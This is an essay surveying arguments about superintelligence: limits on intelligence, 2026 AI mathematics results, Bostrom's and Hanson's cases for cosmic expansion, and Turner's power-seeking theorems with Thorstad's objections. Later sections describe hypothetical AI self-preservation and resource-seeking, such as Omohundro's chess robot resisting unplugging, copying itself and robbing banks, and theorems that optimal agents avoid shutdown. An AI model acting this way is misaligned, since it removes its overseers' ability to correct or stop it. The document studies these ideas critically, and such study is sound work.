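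These results establish the first claim for much of research mathematics, but they also show that current systems have limits. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results for fewer than one in ten. Of the 372 results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

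One of the 2026 results is itself a ceiling. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected that it could reach 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's system found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and then proved that no method can have a lower one.

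People had therefore already achieved 0.63 of the possible 0.75 reduction, or 84%. For tables with a million rows, the remaining reduction amounts to a factor of about five, ignoring constant factors that may cancel the gain in practice. In this case the system was far better than people at finding the answer, but the answer allowed only a modest improvement on what people had built.

The claimed proof is weaker evidence for the second claim, Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, than it first appeared. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that Alpöge released only code and a four-page note, with no paper, and nobody can read 17 million lines of code. But five days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared, and Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it too had passed his checks. Much of the original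 length was evidently unnecessary. The comparison to goldfish also doesn't fit the people involved, who had stated the problem, written the checking programs and understood what the answer meant.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of the solutions OpenAI released in October. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and the two problems "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought another result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

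A machine that finds unexpected uses for a human technique does what the best mathematicians do, but more often and in more fields. This is a difference of degree, as Hanson expected, though it may become a difference in kind. So far, mathematicians have been able to follow every idea these results needed once someone explained it to them. That evidence from the systems of 2026 can't show whether a later system would have ideas that mathematicians couldn't follow.

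### Uneven ability

Philosophers have questioned whether there is a scale of intelligence on which a ceiling could be "near the human level." Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into one number, someone has to decide how much each goal and environment counts. Equally reasonable weightings might place the same system well above humans or below them. People also look less general when judged on goals and environments outside their usual ones, since they can't sense electric fields in water or compute a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

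Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some fields with failures that few humans would make. On this view, a system that fails in such a way may still be highly intelligent, and a brilliant result doesn't prove that it has broad ability.

The test results of late 2026 fit this description. Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of each question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. Kelly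 and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

AI is weaker still at controlling a body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports tests of language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised robot models do better at narrow work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid packed car parts on a production line with 96% success.

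None of this is evidence of a ceiling. Children see and grasp objects easily, which shows that human-level skill at these tasks is possible. Machines have not yet matched it, but they are closing the gap. But a superintelligence must exceed the best humans in nearly every field, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not bring machines closer to that standard in the fields where they are weakest.

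### From intelligence to power

The third claim matters most for catastrophe, and people have argued for it least. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, by lowering an exponent from 1 to 0.9999999999999. On any input a computer could hold, this saves less than one part in a trillion. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected the ideas to become useful once people, or other machines, understood them well enough to apply them elsewhere. Mathematics has often worked that way. Still, the delay shows that a huge advance in one kind of intelligence need not bring a matching advance in what anyone can do.

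Vinge had once suggested a very strong version of the claim, that any goal would be attainable after the singularity if humans could state it and measure success objectively. In his 1998 comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen gave counterexamples. Nothing we know of can send a signal faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, and physicists noticed this only in 1982, although it follows from facts they had known since the 1920s. Some problems in computing, such as finding the output of an enormous circuit from a compressed description of it, cannot be solved efficiently on any ordinary computer. Vinge accepted that these were clear goals that nobody could attain.

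Chaos limits prediction in more everyday situations. Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that when a pinball bounces between round disks, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold at each collision. After twelve collisions, the uncertainty is about 244 million times larger. An initial error the width of an atom is then more than two centimetres, about the size of a disk, so nobody can predict which way the ball will go.

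By the same formula, a measurement a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only about four bounces, because prediction in a chaotic system improves with the logarithm of the precision. At the scale of atoms, quantum uncertainty limits further precision. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that some important things about the future are unknowable at any level of intelligence.

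Critics accepted the physics but disputed its importance. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* agreed that weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, but argued that such limits would not stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that a mind can fall short of omniscience and still be far more intelligent than humans. If asked for a plan, the commenter argued, such a mind would choose one that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

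A commenter on the pinball post made the most useful point, that control can replace prediction. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper, lets it settle and shoots again. This removes the accumulated error, so the player doesn't have to forecast twelve bounces. An agent that can keep intervening needs to predict only as far as its next intervention. Chaos therefore limits distant forecasts and elaborate long-range schemes much more than it limits an agent that can watch events and correct course. But a system with no means of acting on the world can't use this strategy.

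Experiments set another kind of limit. Suppose 10% of patients with some disease die, and a new drug lowers this to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. Because this number comes from chance variation among patients, a more intelligent doctor running the same trial would need just as many, and would have to wait just as long for them to recover or die.

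Intelligence can still help by choosing better things to test. If a cleverer chemist finds a drug that halves the death rate, a trial with about 430 patients per group is enough. Better ideas can probably reduce the need for experiments much more in some fields than in others. The reduction may be large in chip design, where simulations are good, and much smaller in medicine, where nobody can accurately simulate the human body.

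Yudkowsky thought that far less evidence could be enough. In the post that describes his scale, he argued that Einstein used evidence about as efficiently as the US Department of Defense uses money. He calculated that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. The calculation estimates how much faster insight might come if thinking were the only constraint, but not how much there is to find in a given set of data.

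Sometimes the available evidence doesn't contain the answer, so no intelligence could work it out. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that if a sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and uses the key only once, the coded text contains no information about the message except its length, because every message of that length fits it equally well. Most missing data leaves some indirect clues, and a better mind could reconstruct more from them, but never more than they contain.

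Proportionate power is therefore false as a general rule, but for arguments about risk, a machine's advantage over people matters more than its distance from perfection. AI Impacts points out that if humans, with help from narrow AI tools, are already near the ceiling in many important skills, a superintelligence would have little advantage over them. It notes that Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have made an argument of this kind. If people are far from the ceiling, they would be at a serious disadvantage.

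The chess ratings show how lopsided a contest can become when skill can rise well above the best human level. No comparable measurements exist for persuasion, military strategy or running large organisations, where the outcome also depends on money, allies and time.

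## The claim that a superintelligence would expand

Skill and resources give an agent power only if it uses them, and Bostrom thought he could predict how a superintelligence would use them. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity, he listed a few things that people could forecast "with a reasonable degree of confidence", including that the superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

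He was disagreeing with Vinge about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in such a large and old universe. Vinge had suggested that other civilizations had passed through singularities of their own and were now "so weird there's no way to interact with them". But strangeness alone doesn't explain why we see no sign of them, because a mind that nobody could talk to might still take planets apart or surround a star with solar panels, and astronomers could notice that. In his reply, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

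Bostrom gave no argument for the wave in his comment. He also wrote that a superintelligence could have any purpose at all, such as turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, which seems to make the wave harder to predict. The two claims fit together only if expansion serves nearly every purpose, a point he did not yet spell out.

Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would seek to dominate. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to ("Feynman never ran for President"), and that machines might settle in a niche that people don't use, much as people and bacteria share the Earth. Vinge liked the idea and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the world. This is a serious objection to Nielsen,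 because even a few machines that stayed here could compete with people for land and energy.

Near the end of the debate, Mitchell Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin". His result was that a superintelligence would not grow in all directions at just below the speed of light. The parody was fair, because nobody in the debate had yet given a reason to expect such growth that others could examine.

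### What astronomers had assumed

Arguments for expansion also existed outside the futurist forums. In 1960 Freeman Dyson argued that population growth would lead an industrial species to surround its star with structures that capture its light, and that astronomers could look for the structures' waste heat. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler considered von Neumann probes, spacecraft that mine material at each new star and build copies of themselves to send onward. A single launch could fill the galaxy with probes in a few hundred million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Since no probe has turned up here, Tipler concluded that nobody else in the galaxy had ever reached our level.

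Other astronomers expected civilizations to stay small. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, reviewed the dispute and found that each side had built its conclusion into its assumptions. Tipler and his co-author John Barrow assumed cheap, fast travel and population growth at recent human rates. Carl Sagan and William Newman assumed no population growth, because they thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their weapons and only peaceful ones would last. Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, so "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" would fill the galaxy.

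Sagan, Newman and Papagiannis also reasoned about selection, but they thought it would remove expansionist civilizations, whereas Hanson came to think it would remove all the others. The difference is when selection happens. A civilization might destroy itself before it leaves its first planet, but one war can hardly kill all its colonies once they are many light-years apart.

### From park benches to paperclips

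In 1998 Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence that wanted park benches. In 2003, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that well-meaning programmers might build such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. His example was now a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. He cited the 1998 discussion for the idea that superintelligence might emerge within days, although several of the commenters had argued against that idea.

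It is uncertain who first used the paperclip example. The earliest known use is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians on 11 March 2003, which mentions an intelligence devoted to "manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" without introducing it as a new idea. Bostrom's paper was for a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August, and archived copies of his website show that he posted it between 29 July and 5 August, almost five months after Yudkowsky's message. But speakers usually submit papers months before a conference, so Bostrom may have written his passage by March. Yudkowsky believes he used the example in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* credited conversations between the two men around 2003, until an editor changed this to Yudkowsky's post.

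Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose makers aim at some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to people. Both versions still need an argument that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would take over space.

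### The argument from usefulness

Stephen Omohundro (2007), an American computer scientist, supplied that step in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume the following February. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, a system that seeks goals has reason to improve itself. To do that well, it will turn its goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It will then protect this function from changes, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

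He liked to use a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk, the robot tries to stop people from unplugging it and copies itself onto other machines. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. Resources are more useful to the robot if it acquires them early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from having them, and the same reasoning would lead it to expand into space.

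Omohundro offered no calculation. The robot's motive comes from the assumption that it wants to play chess as well as it possibly can, never considers its play good enough, and cares about nothing that a bank robbery would damage.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea more cautiously as the instrumental convergence thesis, which claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He remarked that most people have good reason to file tax returns but no drive to do so.

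The colonization sphere of 1998 returns in this paper, now with an argument:

1. A superintelligence has goals and chooses the actions that best achieve them.
2. For almost any goal, more matter and energy help at least a little. They can become computers, backups, defences or copies of whatever the agent values.
3. Self-copying probes make additional matter and energy very cheap, since the agent pays for one successful launch and the probes do the rest.
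4. Neither its own goals nor any rival makes the expansion costly in some other way.

If all four hold, the agent keeps expanding until nothing more is within reach. Bostrom expected it to stop only when the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies away faster than any probe can follow.

The argument depends mostly on expansion taking few resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet would gain little from a distant star, but it could still use the star's energy to calculate better ways of running the planet or to defend it. If using the star takes almost no resources, even a small gain is enough. Bostrom wrote that agents that would need many resources to expand, or that had powerful competitors, might not find it worthwhile. Later researchers tried to prove parts of the thesis as theorems and tested AI models for signs of it.

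The popular version of the claim leaves out its conditions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The line is a good reason to worry about an indifferent machine, but it assumes that the machine has a use for more atoms and that using ours would not sacrifice anything it cares about.

### The argument from selection

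Hanson's argument does not require most agents to want expansion. Hanson announced it on the Extropians list on 17 March 1998, months before the debate on Vinge. It grew out of a remark by Carl Feynman that selection might determine how colonists at a distant frontier behave, and Hanson thanked Bostrom, Finney, Sandberg and Tipler, among others, for comments. Its premises are about populations:

1. Colonists differ in what they value, or their values change over time.
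2. Colonies are independent enough to act on those differences and pass them on.
3. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first keeps it.
4. The process runs through enough generations for small differences to add up.

It follows that the colonists at the frontier will be those who move fastest, whatever the first settlers wanted.

Suppose two groups of colonists travel ten light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each flight takes twenty years. The first group builds up each new colony for eighty years before launching the next ships, and the second for thirty. The first advances ten light-years per century and the second twenty. After ten thousand years, the second group is a thousand light-years ahead, and the first finds that others have already taken the stars in front of it.

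Haste has a limit, because a colony that leaves too early can't afford enough ships. Hanson wrote the number of new colonies that each colony founds as

G = R/(C·A),

where R is the resources available for launching ships, C is the cost of one ship, and A is the number of ships a colony must launch for one to survive the trip. If G were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could leave a little earlier with fewer ships, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. The frontier therefore moves at the highest speed for which G is at least 1, and there each colony founds, on average, just one successor.

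The fastest colonists use nearly all their resources to reach the next star. Hanson found that such a wave could leave behind lone systems like ours in large, quiet regions full of unused resources, because the few who stayed behind would be hurrying to catch up. His argument supports unlimited spread much better than unlimited use of the resources the colonists pass. He also found conditions under which such colonists would not leave home until economic growth there had begun to slow.

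The second and third premises are the easiest to doubt. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. *Space races* questions the fourth premise. Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, but civilizations that send probes straight to distant galaxies would pass through few. Competition within these civilizations might lead to different strategies.

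### Four hard cases

Bostrom argued that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep expanding, because it can never be completely certain it has made 32. If it maximizes expected utility, it will keep checking, and acquire more resources for the checks, as long as they have no downside for it and it has no better use for its time. This is correct, but it depends heavily on the checks having no downside. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If each check also lowers its utility by one billionth of the value of success, it stops after seven. A tiny aversion to effort is therefore enough to stop it from expanding across the galaxy. Omohundro allowed for this sort of counteraction, though someone has to build it in correctly.

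Marvin Minsky once gave a more natural example of a bounded goal. He suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to help with the search. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing so. But this is weak evidence against Minsky, because a harder problem might give a machine a use for far more computers.

Agents that discount the future pose a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument than he allowed. He considered an agent that discounts future resources at an exponential rate. He argued that it would never stop expanding, because the present value of the resources spent on a future launch shrinks by the same factor as the present value of the resources gained, apart from a constant. That constant includes the discount over the journey, which depends on distance. At 0.01% a year, a twenty-year flight to a neighbouring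 star loses only 0.2% of the value. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light, the same discount rate would make all the matter in Andromeda worth less than one atom today. Such an agent might spread from star to star but would have no reason to send a direct mission to Andromeda.

Impatience is less of a problem for the selection argument, because the colonists who last in Hanson's model have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave of colonization.

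Some agents might value restraint itself. Bostrom's footnotes allow for a superintelligence whose final values require it to leave some technology undeveloped, or that has bound itself by a promise. Such goals may be a tiny share of all possible goals, but engineers don't pick goals at random, and they could try to build an agent with this one. An agent that wants only to avoid taking things itself would not expand, but one that wants the stars to remain untouched by anyone has a reason to send out probes to guard them. Selection doesn't alter a restrained agent's values, but if less restrained agents exist elsewhere, they will control the territory it leaves unclaimed.

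The two arguments differ most clearly in the case of a single dominant agent with no competitor, which Bostrom calls a singleton. The argument from usefulness applies fully, because nobody can oppose the singleton and the probes take few resources to build, but the selection argument doesn't apply, because there is no variety to select from. However, a singleton may not stay single once it spreads. Colonies a thousand light-years apart wait two thousand years for a reply, and if their goals drift in that time, the competition Hanson describes can begin among them. A superintelligence that foresaw this might decide not to expand. Bostrom listed a similar reason for caution, that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make a breakup worse.

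Bostrom admitted that competitors complicate the argument from usefulness in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". For example, an agent that starts late may find nothing left to take. Hanson's argument, however, depends on rivalry. Each argument therefore covers some cases where the other is weak, but neither applies to a lone agent with modest goals and a small penalty for effort.

### How far probes could reach

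Bostrom's argument assumed that expansion would take few resources, and two of his Oxford colleagues, Armstrong and Sandberg, tried to check this. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), they argued that a civilization already spread across its own star system or beyond could launch probes to every galaxy within reach without great difficulty. The title refers to their estimate that about six hours of the Sun's energy output would power the launches.

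Faster probes could reach more galaxies, because the universe is expanding and slower probes would never catch up with the more distant galaxies. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a LessWrong post, puts the number within reach at 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. It adds that aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

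A rough calculation makes it believable that launching the probes would take only a small share of the Sun's energy. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules of kinetic energy. Sending one to each of the 116 million galaxies takes about 1.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in four seconds. Launching 4.13 billion of them at 99% of the speed of light takes less energy than the Sun gives off in two hours. These figures leave out losses and the fuel for slowing down, and they assume that someone has already built the collectors around the Sun. At humanity's present rate of energy use, supplying the energy for the slower launch would take more than two million years.

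Armstrong and Sandberg showed what a civilization could do if it wanted to, but made no claim about motive. Their result therefore supports the third premise of Bostrom's argument but not the other three. It also sharpens the Fermi paradox, because the civilizations that could have reached us now include those of other galaxies. As a comment on the paper in SciTechDaily points out, if advanced civilizations all refrain from colonizing, the tendency must be so strong that not one civilization in billions of galaxies did otherwise.

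### Grabby aliens

Hanson returned to the subject with Martin and two other colleagues in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), where they tried to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution may have needed several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so advanced life should mostly appear in the very distant future. Hanson and his colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should arrive after us, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

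Their explanation is a deadline. Some civilizations become "grabby", and once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise in an empty region. Anyone who finds an empty sky must therefore have appeared early. The model has only three parameters:

- the power n, which they take from the history of life on Earth, with a middle estimate of 6;
- the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, which they infer by treating our own date as typical;
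- the speed at which they expand, which must be high because we don't see any.

If civilizations expand fast, nearly everyone who looks at the sky will see none of them, because any civilization close enough to see will usually have arrived already. Suppose one starts to expand a billion light-years away. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, its first light reaches us after a billion years. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after that, and we could watch it coming in the meantime. At 99% of the speed of light, it arrives only about ten million years after its first light.

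Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They also estimate that the chance of a quiet civilization later turning grabby must be below about one in ten thousand for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our galaxy.

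Grabby civilizations are defined as ones that expand, visibly alter the regions they control, and never die out unless others displace them, so none of this derives expansion from a motive. Hanson and colleagues say that our own descendants may not become grabby, and perhaps shouldn't. If nobody expanded, there would be no deadline, and our early date would need another explanation. For example, planets around small, long-lived stars might be uninhabitable because of flares or the loss of their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues object that such explanations assume advanced life can arise only in much the way it did on Earth. Our early date is some evidence that others expand, but only to the extent that this objection succeeds.

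### What an empty sky can show

We see no sign of other civilizations, but this is evidence against expansion only if there were civilizations that could have expanded. Suppose ten thousand had arisen close enough for us to see, and each had a 99.9% chance of staying at home. The chance that all of them stayed would be about one in 22,000. If only one had arisen, the chance of an empty sky would be 99.9%, and it would still be 50% if half of all civilizations expanded. Nobody knows how many have arisen. The calculation also assumes that civilizations decide independently. If every advanced mind discovers the same good reason to stay at home, ten thousand civilizations are no more likely to produce an exception than one.

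We see no alien civilizations in the sky, which is evidence against the combination of three claims: that technological civilizations are common, that nearly all of them expand, and that they do so slowly and conspicuously. This evidence doesn't show which of the three is false. The absence of aliens on Earth doesn't tell us much by itself, because if grabby aliens had taken the Earth before humans evolved, there would be no humans to observe it.

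A superintelligence that killed its makers and expanded through space would be just as visible as makers who had survived and expanded. People sometimes suggest that we see no alien civilizations because superintelligent machines destroy their makers everywhere, but this explanation works only if the machines then stay put.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues from the evidence that loud civilizations, those that capture the energy of a whole galaxy, are rare or absent, but it does not rule out quiet machines that spread without capturing that much energy. Quiet machines call for a different search, and the paper favours looking for faint signs of technology and for objects left behind. It cites a proposal to search photographs of the Moon for alien artefacts. Hanson and colleagues predict that astronomers should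 find long circular arcs across the sky if the regions that aliens control look only slightly different from the rest of space and their borders advance more slowly than the model assumes.

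## Tests of the claim that AI would seek power

Researchers have looked for more direct evidence than astronomy can provide of what a machine built on Earth would seek. They have examined one part of the expansion premise, Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Some have tried to state and prove this argument as theorems. Others have put language models in situations where survival, resources or extra access might help them finish a task, and recorded what the models did.

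Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI published an early theorem in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines their model in detail. In the model, a superintelligence divides resources among the regions of a universe and adds up how much it values the state of each. It prefers to strip a region it doesn't care about whenever the resources would be worth more to it elsewhere. This is a simple version of the expansion premise. But the agent harms people in the model only if it cares little about the region where they live, and whether AI would be like that is disputed.

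### How many goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally how many of the goals an agent might have give it a reason to keep its options open. Their theorems, finalized in 2021, are the best known of this kind.

In the formal model, an environment is a set of states, and actions move the agent from one state to another. A goal assigns a numerical reward to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it passes through, but a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a plan that earns the largest possible total of these discounted rewards.

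Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most the agent can earn from s onwards under one list of rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change that. E averages over many possible lists of rewards, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. Power is the average reward per step that the agent could expect if someone picked its goal at random.

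Their example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't reverse any of these choices. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state forever. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and can visit the other only by going back and forth.

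If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The inner states on the right have a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. For a very patient agent, the state on the left where it can stay has a power of about 0.58.

These figures depend on how someone draws the goals. If the only goal in the draw rewards nothing but shutdown, shutdown has more power than either room. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim that covers every list of rewards. Take any list, rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how often each option comes out best. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with the following numbers, where the start and both entrances have a reward of 0:

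| Arrangement | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | shut down |
| Rearranged | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | go right |
| Rearranged again | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | go left |

The last row applies to a fairly patient agent. Shutdown gives a reward of 2 at every step, while the left room gives nothing on entry and 3 at every step after that, so going left is better only if γ is above 2/3.

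These eight numbers can be placed in 1,680 ways. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, the right room is best in 681 of them, the left room in 417 and shutdown in 321. The other 261 are ties.

Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room. Whenever a list of rewards makes the left room better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the right room better, so the left room can't be better under more rearrangements than the right. The right room also gives the agent one extra option, because the agent can stay in either of its inner states, and this makes the right room better under more rearrangements than the left.

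Turner and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of rewards among states, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once can reach only one final screen, but a player who survives can end up in thousands of other situations. An agent therefore does better by surviving under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

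Turner and colleagues conjecture, by extrapolation rather than proof, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This is the claim that matters most for the expansion premise. They also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from anyone else.

The option with more power is not always the more likely choice. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. This can happen because power is an average, so an option can have more power even if it is slightly worse for most goals, as long as it is much better for the rest.

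### Thorstad's objections

Bostrom defined instrumental convergence in one long sentence. Thorstad separates two claims in it and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

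He thinks people often defend the claim about usefulness and then assume the claim about catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of a state that seeks power without destroying its competitors, because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of their people.

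A modest concern for people protects them less when an agent has more to gain by ignoring it. Bostrom's superintelligence could gain whole galaxies, far more than any bank robber could. But it would give up very little by taking the galaxies and leaving the Earth alone, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems show only that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, and that an agent could avoid shutdown without wanting to take over the world. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which an agent whose goal is to save the whales would also want.

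He objects to the counting by imagining that the shutdown state in the small environment is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the agent can stay in any of them. Of the thirteen places where it could now remain for ever, ten are in Dreamland, so roughly three quarters of rearrangements favour going there. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could remove the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland. If it fails because an intelligent agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike, then we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent would choose, even in the original case with shutdown.

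A defender could answer that the states open to an active machine are not all alike. A machine that stays on can build, trade or travel, and many goals would rank the results very differently. This seems right to me as far as goals about the outside world are concerned,

 but it replaces the counting with an assumption about what the agent cares about.

Thorstad's main point is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The number of rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of the rearranged values, but he doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, training doesn't shape an AI system's values by shuffling them.

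In his 2024 paper, Thorstad had also objected that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. Hibbard had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. Thorstad accepts that an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it, but he thinks that anyone who expects AI to lack moral motivation has to argue for that view.

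His own evidence on this point comes from an exchange with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. He told it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a question may not match what it would do when it can act.

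### What training leaves open

Turner now regrets the work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 post, he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving such theorems. He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want to maximize reward. This method trains a system by rewarding desired behaviour, which can shape the system's habits without making reward its goal.

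The original theorems cover only agents that act optimally, which trained systems in complicated environments rarely do. Later theorems are meant to describe real systems more closely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the tendency to seek power does not require optimal behaviour. The agent need only be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

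Suppose a delivery robot can reach one warehouse through door A and four others through door B, and that it settles for any warehouse it considers good enough. If its goal makes only one of the five good enough, the robot goes through door B for four of the five possible goals, even though it never looks for the best warehouse.

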